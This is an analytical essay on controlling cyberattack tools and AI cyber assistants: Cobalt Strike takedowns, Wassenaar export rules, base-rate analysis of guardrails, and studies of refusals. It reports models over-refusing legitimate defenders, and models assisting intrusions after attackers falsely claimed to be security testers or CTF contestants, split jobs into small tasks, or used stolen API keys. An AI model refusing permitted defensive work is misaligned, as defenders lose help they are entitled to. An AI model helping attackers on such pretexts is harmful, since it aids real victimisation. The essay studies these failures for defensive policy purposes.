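On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. Attackers use these servers to control the copies installed on victims' machines. The three organisations looked for the servers and notified the internet providers and national response teams that could take them offline. Their case included copyright claims, because the criminals were altering and distributing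 Fortra's and Microsoft's code. Moore couldn't have made the same claim about Metasploit, because he had released it under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it.

Police followed with Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency that ended in coordinated takedowns in July 2024. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and that 593 had gone offline by March 2025. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell 80% over two years. The company had seized more than 200 domains, and the average time from detecting a server to taking it down had dropped to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

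An 80% drop is impressive, but Fortra is counting misuse of its own product. Some criminals may have learned to hide their servers better, and others have probably moved to different tools, so attacks overall may have fallen much less. Even so, the campaign made a stolen tool harder to use, which vetting alone hadn't done.

In December 2026 Fortra revoked every Cobalt Strike licence after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, announced a new version that works the same but doesn't run on the old licences. Martin (2026), in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*, notes that the company hadn't explained what part AI played, how the attackers got in or whether they took any licensing material. Paying customers had to wait for new licences, while anyone with a cracked copy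 could presumably keep using it.

### The Wassenaar control

Governments have tried to restrict attack tools through export rules. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement (41 in 2013) agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods that need an export licence, and each country writes the lists into its own law. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software", mainly because companies were selling spyware such as FinFisher to governments that used it against dissidents.

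The rule defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The rule restricted the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology (technical know-how) for developing it. It didn't restrict intrusion software itself, so a traveller carrying an infected laptop didn't break it.

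The definition was based on how the software worked, regardless of whether the target's owner had agreed to its use. An exploit written to confirm a flaw can easily meet this definition, because it often defeats a protection and makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The 2013 text excluded a few tools, such as debuggers, but Just Security found it hard to see how a country could regulate products like FinFisher on these terms without also affecting vulnerability information and automatic updaters.

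Disclosure was at risk because explaining a flaw properly often means explaining how to exploit it. A researcher in Texas who sent such an explanation to a vendor in Germany might have been exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and would have needed a licence first. Waiting for it could have used up much of a 90-day disclosure deadline. Incident response had the same problem, because investigators in different countries send each other the attackers' tools. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) emphasised the risk to sharing the software that criminals use to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

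The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its version in May 2015. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015), written for customers who wondered what would happen to Metasploit, explained that showing source code to a foreign colleague in the same office can count as an export under American law. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* describes a "deluge" of comments, many warning that the rule would discourage legitimate research. The government then asked the other members to renegotiate. They refused most of the changes in December 2016 but agreed to exemptions a year later, which Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, counts as an American success.

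The negotiators based the exemptions on why information is exchanged and who receives it. Under the 2017 text, the controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or for coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. "Cyber incident response" is also exempt and has a similar definition. The negotiators also narrowed the software control from programs that operate or communicate with intrusion software to those that provide "command and control" over it. The members exempted updates that the system's owner has authorised as well.

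Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure expert and one of the American negotiators, called the changes substantial in an opinion piece for The Hill. She still uses the episode as a warning, comparing the 2013 wording to the 2026 export order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

Companies still need permission to export platforms for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and exploit know-how that goes to a buyer with no role in fixing the flaw. In the United States, a licence exception in force since 2022 covers many of these exports, but not when the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) covers details such as whether exploit technology changes category when someone sends it to disclose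 a vulnerability. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, has published a guide to help governments apply such controls to commercial hacking products, including checks on the buyer and the intended use.

The rules exempt anything already in the public domain, which leaves a large gap. The paid editions of Metasploit may need a licence, but the free one generally doesn't, even though it contains the same exploits. Export rules also don't stop theft. The US government restricts exports of Cobalt Strike under a category for encryption software, and Fortra reports every foreign sale to the government, but these controls didn't affect people who downloaded a cracked copy.

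The 2017 exemptions would be hard to turn into a guardrail. A researcher who e-mails an exploit to a vendor knows who will receive it, but a company hosting a cyber assistant sees the user's request and the model's answer and usually can't tell where the user will send that answer.

### Do open tools help defenders more?

The histories of published attack tools are weaker evidence than people often suppose that the tools help defenders more than attackers. Many security professionals believe they do, because attackers will find or build tools anyway, whereas a busy administrator will only use something free and convenient. SATAN didn't cause the disaster people expected, but Farmer's survey suggests that it didn't lead to the expected repairs either. Moore says that thousands of professionals rely on Metasploit, which is good evidence that it is useful, but he has no comparable figure for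 intruders.

Cobalt Strike complicates the comparison because its makers tried to restrict it, yet its criminal use is the best documented of any of these tools. Vetting may still have helped, since it kept some criminals on old copies and an open release might have led to even more abuse. But the thefts also suggest that skilled criminals choose tools for their quality, and will steal a good one even when others are free.

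The case for openness seems strongest for a tool like SATAN, which told its users how to fix every problem it found. It is weaker for Metasploit, where defenders benefit only if they patch before attackers arrive. It is weakest for a product like Cobalt Strike, because no single patch protects a network against an intruder who is good at hiding.

All three tools mostly repeat attacks that people already understand. SATAN checked for a short list of known problems, and a site that fixed them was safe from it. Each exploit in Metasploit targets a particular flaw, usually one that defenders can look up. Cobalt Strike doesn't look for flaws. CERT/CC could tell administrators what to fix before SATAN came out, but nobody can do that before the release of a cyber assistant that finds new vulnerabilities.

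Fuzzers are a closer precedent. These programs find new flaws by feeding software huge amounts of malformed input until something crashes. Good ones have been free for many years, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service has used them to find thousands of vulnerabilities in open-source projects, which maintainers have then fixed. This is probably the best precedent for releasing a flaw-finding system openly. But turning a crash into an exploit is difficult, and until recently only skilled people could do it. A model that can also do that work gives unskilled attackers much more help than a fuzzer does.

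The history of open tools therefore supports the open release of a model that explains known flaws, runs existing scanners or adapts published exploits, at least if it doesn't make those scanners and exploits much easier to use. That history provides very little evidence on whether to release a model that can find and exploit new flaws by itself. A developer could check which kind of model it has by testing the model on software with unpublished flaws and comparing the results with those of existing tools.

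The lesson about piracy applies to both kinds of model. Fortra's vetting failed once copies were running on machines Fortra didn't control, and a developer that releases open weights lacks that control from the start. Fortra and the police then recovered some control because a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike has to contact a server, which investigators can find and shut down, whereas a downloaded model can run without contacting one.

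## Defenders refused help in a college cyber defence contest

Most companies that host a cyber assistant have it refuse some requests. In March 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, published an estimate of how often such refusals affect defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that students wrote for the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect a live network while professional testers attack it. The contest permits this activity, so the researchers treat every refusal as blocking a defender.

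### What the models refused

The study covered three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has open weights. Each conversation had one prompt and one answer.

| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
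| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With both attack vocabulary and authorisation | 50.0% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

A program found the refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, such as "I can't help", references to policy and warnings about misuse. The researchers counted flat refusals, refusals with an explanation, and advice that avoided the details as refusals. Scale's blog post on the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals only, but the paper's figure includes all three types.

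The program recorded a refusal if a response contained any phrase on its list. The list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which also appear in helpful answers. For example, the program would have counted an explanation of how to remove a "potentially malicious" file as a refusal.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and mostly agreed with each other. They labelled 35% of the answers as refusals, while the program labelled 50%. The program matched their majority verdict 80% of the time. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 answers it flagged were not refusals, and that it missed about five real ones.

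The paper concludes that its rates are upper bounds, but this isn't certain. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full dataset, so flagged answers must have been overrepresented among those checked by hand. If the researchers drew flagged and unflagged answers in equal numbers, missed refusals would make up a larger share of the full dataset than of the hand-checked answers, and the true overall rate would still be about 12%. But many individual labels would be wrong, which is a bigger problem for the smaller groups in the table.

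### Attack words and claims of authorisation

The attack vocabulary was a list of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Models refused prompts containing one of these words 2.72 times as often as other prompts. The paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent, but the second group is the rest of the dataset. A student who writes "payload" is probably working on a different task from one who asks about a firewall rule, so the task may explain some of the difference in refusal rates.

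The published rates also imply that only about 120 prompts contained any of the eleven attack words, and that roughly 255 of the 291 refused prompts contained none. Students would therefore still have met most of the refusals if they had avoided those words.

The study predicted refusals better from the prompts' embeddings than from their attack words and statements of authorisation. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers trained small classifiers on different kinds of information to predict whether a model would refuse. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random refused prompt above a random answered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Embeddings alone scored 0.827, while attack words and statements of authorisation together scored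 only 0.572. Of the ten prompts with embeddings closest to a refused prompt's, an average of 32.7% were also refused, against 12.3% for an answered prompt.

Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse requests based on whether their overall meaning resembles something harmful, rather than on particular words. This seems plausible, but the labelling program may have contributed to the pattern. Answers about malware often contain phrases like "potentially malicious", which the program can mislabel as refusals, so an embedding that captures the topic would predict these mistakes as well as real refusals.

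Most surprisingly, models refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students signalled authorisation with phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) or "authorized", nearly twice the rate for other prompts. To test whether the phrases themselves were responsible, the researchers had a language model remove the signs of authorisation and keep the technical content. The refusal rate on those tasks fell to 13.7%.

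In one example, a student preparing for a contest try-out asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and Llama refused. It answered a reworded request that called the try-out a "cybersecurity challenge" and mentioned improving skills instead of training "our cyber athletes". The new wording still suggests a contest, and someone who didn't know the student could reasonably doubt that either request was defensive.

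The rewording test is also weaker than it looks. Judging by the published rates, about 130 prompts contained a statement of authorisation, so the fall in the refusal rate amounts to roughly ten refusals. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, and the researchers describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused. If they rewrote only those, the refusal rate could not have risen. Sending the original prompts again would have shown how much of the fall was chance, but the paper doesn't report doing this. The 50% rate for prompts with both attack words and authorisation seems to come from about five refusals in ten prompts.

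### Which tasks suffered

The highest refusal rate was for system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into. This is odd, because hardening involves less attacking than almost anything else on the list. Refusals for malware analysis are easier to understand, since the student has to show the model malicious code or describe it. But the labelling program was most likely to mislabel help as refusal in answers about malware, so the true rate for malware analysis could be well below 34.3%.

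The program also used keywords to sort prompts into tasks, putting each prompt in the first category that matched. Log analysis came last, so a prompt about logs that mentioned malware, a breach, a password or a firewall would have gone into another category. This makes it less impressive that the models refused none of the prompts left in that last category.

The study also doesn't establish how much the refusals hurt the students. Its methods section describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its contest score, but no result is given. Students could have rephrased refused questions, and single prompts can't show whether that worked. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defensive agents, which may simply fail when a model refuses a step.

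Even with these problems, the study is good evidence that the 2024 models refused a noticeable minority of legitimate requests. It includes no attackers, so we can't tell from it whether the models were good at telling defenders from attackers. A model that refused 12% of defenders would be fairly useful if it also refused 95% of attackers, but just a nuisance if it refused attackers at the same 12% rate.

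### Newer models

Newer models catch more malicious requests, but several of them also refuse more defenders. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to the company's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, as reproduced in *Claude Code*, that model refused 96.72% of malicious tasks and completed 92.75% of the dual-use and benign ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% and completed 97.47%, though with slightly different instructions.

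The most detailed measurement, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026), tested ten models on 430 vulnerabilities, most of them real and already public and a few from security puzzles. For each vulnerability, the researchers made three requests: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable attack. The researchers treated the explanations and the 157 proofs of concept at levels 1 and 2 as safe, and everything else as risky.

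They checked the scale by giving two models a finished proof of concept and asking for an exploit. At level 4, one model's successes rose from 15 out of 27 to 26 out of 27. So there is a real difference between proofs of concept that a guardrail could detect. The experts often disagreed about exact levels, but pairs of them put a proof of concept on the same side of the line between safe and risky 82% of the time.

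Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, because all five turned down every proof of concept, however harmless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused the fewest safe requests, almost all of them proofs of concept. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused the most, including nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw, which is ordinary defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote some proofs of concept, but it refused 93.0% of the safer ones and 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. The three open-weight models each refused between zero and ten of the 1,290 requests.

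These rates aren't comparable with the contest's 12.2% because the students asked about things they wanted to know, while two thirds of the benchmark's requests were for proofs of concept or exploits. A defender who spends the day on firewall rules and log files would be refused far less often than the benchmark's requests were. Saebo and colleagues also ran each request only once.

The type of guardrail causing refusals has probably changed too. The contest study searched the text of answers, so it probably measured mostly refusals the models were trained to give. In the benchmark, the companies' filters produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Some of the filters' mistakes may be deliberate, because Anthropic builds a safety margin into its classifiers.

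Saebo and colleagues also tested whether stating a purpose changes how models respond. They gave models a set of 50 tasks with one of four introductions, in which the user claimed to be a student, a company's own security engineer, a hired penetration tester or someone benchmarking the model. The introductions made little difference to three of the five models. Opus 5.5's rate of helping with safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. The contest study's result therefore isn't a general rule about language models, because a claim of good purpose can reduce one model's help to defenders and make another more likely to help attackers.

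In a real incident in July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Staff first tried to use leading hosted models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

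According to SANS, a security training organisation, the intruders were models that OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals. The SANS writer, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in open-weight models, gives the same advice, but it also says the incident is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

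### Why the words alone can't settle intent

Better guardrails would fix some of these mistakes. For example, the filter on Opus 4.8 blocked the safer proofs of concept more often than the dangerous ones, even though the experts usually agreed on which were dangerous. But when a defender and an attacker would write the same request, no guardrail can distinguish them from the text alone.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Before reading a request, a developer can estimate the odds that its sender is an attacker from the share of attackers among all senders. These are the prior odds. The request then changes them according to its likelihood ratio, which is how often attackers send such a request divided by how often defenders do:

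odds after reading = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If an attacker is three times as likely as a defender to send a particular request, receiving it triples the odds that the sender is an attacker. If both are equally likely to send it, the odds don't change. "Find vulnerabilities in this code" probably changes them little. A request for a ransom note raises them much more, because hardly any defender needs one.

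Linder and colleagues likewise argue that a developer can't reliably deduce intent from a request alone. They asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and then delete the logs. All three refused when the request had one introduction but complied when the same request had another. They would instead treat a request that legitimate users rarely make as a weak sign of malice. They suggest that a later version might also consider how often attackers make it, which would amount to estimating the likelihood ratio.

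When attackers are rare, even a request with a high likelihood ratio usually comes from a defender. Suppose a company receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are hostile, and its filter blocks 95% of the hostile requests and 5% of the rest. It then blocks 95 requests from attackers and 4,995 from defenders, so about 1.9% of the requests it blocks are hostile. A block has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 5, or 19, so it raises the odds that a request is hostile from 1:999 to 19:999.

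For half of its blocks to fall on attackers, this filter would have to wrongly block fewer than one defender in a thousand. Catching more attackers would barely help, because even if it caught every one, 98% of its blocks would still fall on defenders. The result depends on the assumed share of hostile requests. If one request in 20 were hostile, half of the same filter's blocks would fall on attackers.

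Security staff have had this problem with intrusion alarms for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small office whose computers log a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If the alarm catches every intrusion but also goes off for one harmless record in a thousand, only about 2% of the alarms are real. Axelsson expected people to start ignoring an alarm even if a much larger share of its alerts were real. A filter keeps blocking requests however often it is wrong, but the defenders it keeps blocking may well go to another provider.

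A filter isn't necessarily too strict just because most of the people it blocks are defenders. The filter in the example blocks about 53 defenders for each attacker. That is justified if the attacker would have used the answer to shut down a hospital and each defender loses five minutes, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from an open-weight model.

Anthropic's figures for its own models suggest the same trade-off. Mythos Preview was about 13 times as likely to refuse a malicious task as to leave a legitimate one uncompleted, while Sonnet 4.6 was about 32 times as likely. Some of the uncompleted tasks may have been ordinary failures. If most were refusals, though, Mythos Preview let fewer attackers through than Sonnet 4.6, but its refusals were weaker evidence that the person asking was an attacker.

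The likelihood ratio also suggests a more charitable explanation of why claiming authorisation didn't help the students. Anyone can make the claim, and attackers do make it falsely. Only about one in twenty of the students' prompts included it. If attackers' prompts include it more often, a model is right to treat it as evidence of an attacker, even though that inference would be wrong for every student in the contest. Testing this would require prompts from real attackers.

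### Conversations, targets and account history

If a second warning sign also had a likelihood ratio of 19 and was independent of the first, it would raise the chance that the sender is an attacker from 1.9% to about 27%. A third such sign would raise it to about 87%. But signs within one conversation are rarely independent. Someone who asks about an exploit will naturally go on to ask about payloads, whatever their intent.

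Longer conversations can expose an attacker who splits a job into smaller requests, and can show what the user does with an answer, such as writing a fix. But the Hugging Face staff supplied far more context than a normal user would, and it made them look more suspicious because it consisted of attack commands. Campbell reports that describing an active incident made models slightly more likely to help the students, but that the benefit disappeared when attack words or claims of authorisation were present.

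Saebo and colleagues tried letting GPT-5.6 Terra keep its earlier work on a vulnerability when it moved on to the proof of concept and the exploit. Its refusals on a set of 50 tasks fell only from 44 to 41. They tested one model in one run, and the history contained only work on the same vulnerability, so we can infer little from this result about what a week of someone's ordinary conversations would reveal.

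The target, when there is one, can help more in telling defenders from attackers. A model with internet access can often see whether it is dealing with a practice server or a working hospital website. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* tested whether eight models used this information. When harmless practice pages appeared under the addresses of real organisations, four of the models refused at least 99% of the time. When the researchers added vulnerable pages to copies of real sites that kept their real addresses, six of the eight almost never refused. A model looked at the site first and then refused in only 18 of 800 attempts. The two tests differed in their instructions as well as their sites, and models often cited the stated limits of the job as their reason for going ahead.

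Many of the models recognised a real site when the researchers asked them about it, but had gone ahead anyway. Training could presumably fix that, but it wouldn't establish whether the user had permission. A company could require the user to prove control of the site, for example by placing a code on it, but an intruder who had already broken in could do that too. Much security work also has no target to inspect, because the user is studying a copy of software on their own computer.

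An account's history changes the prior odds that its requests are hostile. Suppose that one request in 20,000 is hostile among customers with a long record of security work, and one in 50 among new anonymous accounts. Of the requests blocked by the filter in the earlier example, about 0.1% would be hostile in the first group and 28% in the second. It would make sense to relax the filter for the established customers and keep it for the newcomers, which is the basic idea behind verified access.

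This would do little for a student who opens an account for the contest weekend, since that account would look much like one a criminal had just created. Attackers can also steal an established account. Axelsson mentions that when a system learns what is normal for each user, an attacker can gradually teach it that suspicious behaviour is normal.

A company can also wait for several warning signs before it acts against an account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such policies for intrusion alarms. Responding to every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers. Waiting should spare many defenders, but attackers keep getting answers in the meantime.

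## Attackers who claimed to be security testers

Models refused the students in the defence contest more often when they truthfully said they were authorised. Attackers make similar claims falsely, and in November 2025 Anthropic and Google each described a case in which its own model had accepted such a claim.

### The false security firm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation run through Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state, though Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic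 confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They had also built a system that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed these to separate copies of Claude, which didn't see the whole plan. Jobs such as scanning a network or checking whether a password works are a normal part of a penetration test. Most of the group's tools were also free programs that real testers use, so using them was little evidence of an attack.

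Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate partly on the pace of requests, which reached several per second at the peak. The operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

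The cover story worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days tracing the operation and banned accounts as it found them, so some may have stayed open for days after the first detection. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

By then the group had already stolen data. At one technology company, it had Claude search internal databases, pull out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic analysis (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the model packaged tens of thousands of proprietary records for removal. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams. Banning the accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell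 how long it went unnoticed.

### The false contestant

The attacker in Google's case, whom the company links to China, asked Google's Gemini model to find vulnerabilities on a system that had already been compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer wouldn't be safe. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), the attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a game for practising hacking. Gemini answered with information that could help exploit the system.

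Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, reports that the attacker kept using the story for several weeks, for exploitation, phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) and developing web shells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server. Google eventually disabled the accounts and other assets involved, and used what it learned to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

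Google didn't explain how it had spotted the attacker. It also didn't say how many victims there were, so the harm done before Google acted is much less clear than in the GTG-1002 case. At least one system was already compromised when the attacker first asked for help, but it is hard to say how much Gemini's answers contributed to the attack.

Google accepts that the same questions would have been benign coming from a real contestant. Its new safeguards are supposed to refuse this kind of attack in future, but Google hasn't reported how many real contestants they also refuse.

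The same report describes TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group that used Gemini to research malware. When Gemini refused requests, the group pretended to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. It then asked for help with a script that contained the address of its own control server and an encryption key, and this information helped Google disrupt the wider campaign.

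### One request and many

Most of GTG-1002's requests, viewed individually, looked like plausible technical tasks, perhaps with a claim to come from a security firm. Someone would have had to look at many requests and accounts together to see the speed, the number of targets and the progression from scanning to theft.

Anthropic says that each of the separate jobs looked legitimate in isolation. That is plausible for the scanning but less so for everything that followed. A hired tester may need to prove that customer records can be accessed, but rarely has a reason to download them in bulk and rank them by intelligence value. Those later requests could have been grounds for a guardrail to stop the work, whether or not the story about the security firm was true.

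To find out what distinguishes the most dangerous users, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's behaviour to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. They concluded that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it chained the techniques together, with the model carrying out one stage after another and deciding what to try next.

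The best single warning sign was asking for help with lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network. Only 54 of the accounts did this, and their average risk score was 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. But everyone in the dataset had been banned, so the study shows how common these signs are among attackers but not among legitimate testers. Real red teams also move between machines, and some presumably automate it, so the study can't show how well either sign separates the two groups.

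In the Gemini case, two requests were enough to raise a doubt, because the user changed their story right after a refusal. But this is weak evidence, since plenty of honest people reword a refused request, as the student did to get Llama's help with a contest. The following weeks should have been more revealing, because many capture-the-flag competitions last only a weekend and contestants don't usually need help with phishing.

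TEMP.Zagros is an exception because it revealed its server's address in the script it shared. A company can learn little from an address without other information about who uses it, but Google already had a team tracking the group.

These conversations could not establish permission, but the targets knew whether they had hired anyone. A host could ask them before letting a model attack a live system, which would have exposed GTG-1002 quickly. But asking every target would be slow, and it would spoil some legitimate tests, because companies often keep a red team's work secret from most of their own staff.

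### What the 2026 reports add

Google continued to find false professional claims. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes how APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security researcher trying out a new tool and had Gemini analyse the results of tests against specific American targets. Google says this makes it harder to tell a routine security assessment from malicious reconnaissance, though the named targets at least gave it something to investigate.

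By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) had reported in its next edition that attackers "often" use expert cybersecurity personas. Its example is the group UNC2814, which used invented scenarios to get help finding flaws in routers and other devices. Some of these prompts tell the model to act as a security expert, which honest users also routinely do, and don't claim that the user is one. Google doesn't separate the two kinds of prompt, so "often" is only a rough guide to how many attackers lie about their jobs.

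Anthropic's reports give a different impression. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its accounts of the cyber cases don't mention anyone falsely claiming a security job. They do describe a lot of damage:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. From a government technology authority in North Africa it took more than 300,000 national identity records.
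- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.
- One French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got inside at least 14.

Several of these attackers stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, from Anthropic's customers. This hid them better than a false job title would. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys and mixed its requests with those of the keys' real owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An account's good history would normally be a reason to trust its requests, but in these cases the real owners had built that history, not the attackers.

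Other attackers had real connections to security work. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, and identified two of its members as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. A criminal who broke into companies and extorted them claimed that two of the victims had also paid bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000. If that is true, this person could have shown evidence of legitimate security research while committing the crimes. Identity checks would have to deal with people like these as well as impostors.

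OpenAI's 2026 reports are less useful here because they concentrate on other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) mostly covers scams and covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) are also about influence operations. For intrusions, the company's October 2025 report is more useful. According to CyberScoop, investigators had to sort through a "gray zone" of dual-use requests, because OpenAI said its model had already rejected nearly all the openly malicious ones. Users mostly made innocuous requests that needed no cover story, such as help debugging an ordinary program, and probably put the answers to malicious use elsewhere.

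False professional claims therefore still seem common, at least on Gemini, but none of these reports gives a rate. Many of the worst cases Anthropic published in 2026 apparently didn't depend on such claims. A guardrail that ignored every claim about the user's job would remove one advantage from attackers, but it wouldn't stop them from using stolen accounts or making requests that look harmless without any explanation.

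### The cases nobody caught

A reasonable objection is that these cases are few and that the companies caught them. Hosted models have an enormous number of users, so a few dozen published operations don't prove that guardrails usually fail. The bans and the warnings to victims were also benefits of hosting.

Undetected cases aren't in the record. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable or novel. It also selected the 832 accounts from those it had banned, because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques. Within that group, the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using models for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

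The attackers we know about may also have been unusually easy to notice. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests faster than any person could, and TEMP.Zagros revealed its own server address. A patient attacker with one victim and a few questions a day would leave much less evidence. Google's May report describes attackers who automatically register and rotate accounts, so that no account builds up a long history. Attackers can also divide their work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that some attackers use different models at different stages.

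There is some direct evidence of misuse that a host's own monitoring didn't find first. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that they had developed the exploit with an AI model, but didn't think the model was Gemini. It learned of this by finding the exploit, and may have prevented its use. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. That operation didn't involve hacking, but it shows that an operation can use a hosted model until someone outside the company notices.

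Threat reports also leave out some of the guardrails' successes. An attacker who gives up after one refusal probably won't appear in them, and neither will one who never tries because the model has a reputation for refusing. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate the share of attackers that guardrails miss, because they could overstate or understate it. Researchers could get a better estimate by starting with break-ins that victims or outside investigators had discovered, working out which ones involved a hosted model, and counting how many of those the host had already flagged.

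Detection also has to come early to help the first victim. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If a host needs several days of activity to tell an attacker from a tester, it can still protect later targets, but the first company's data will already have been stolen.

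## Claude Mythos Preview and the head start given to chosen defenders

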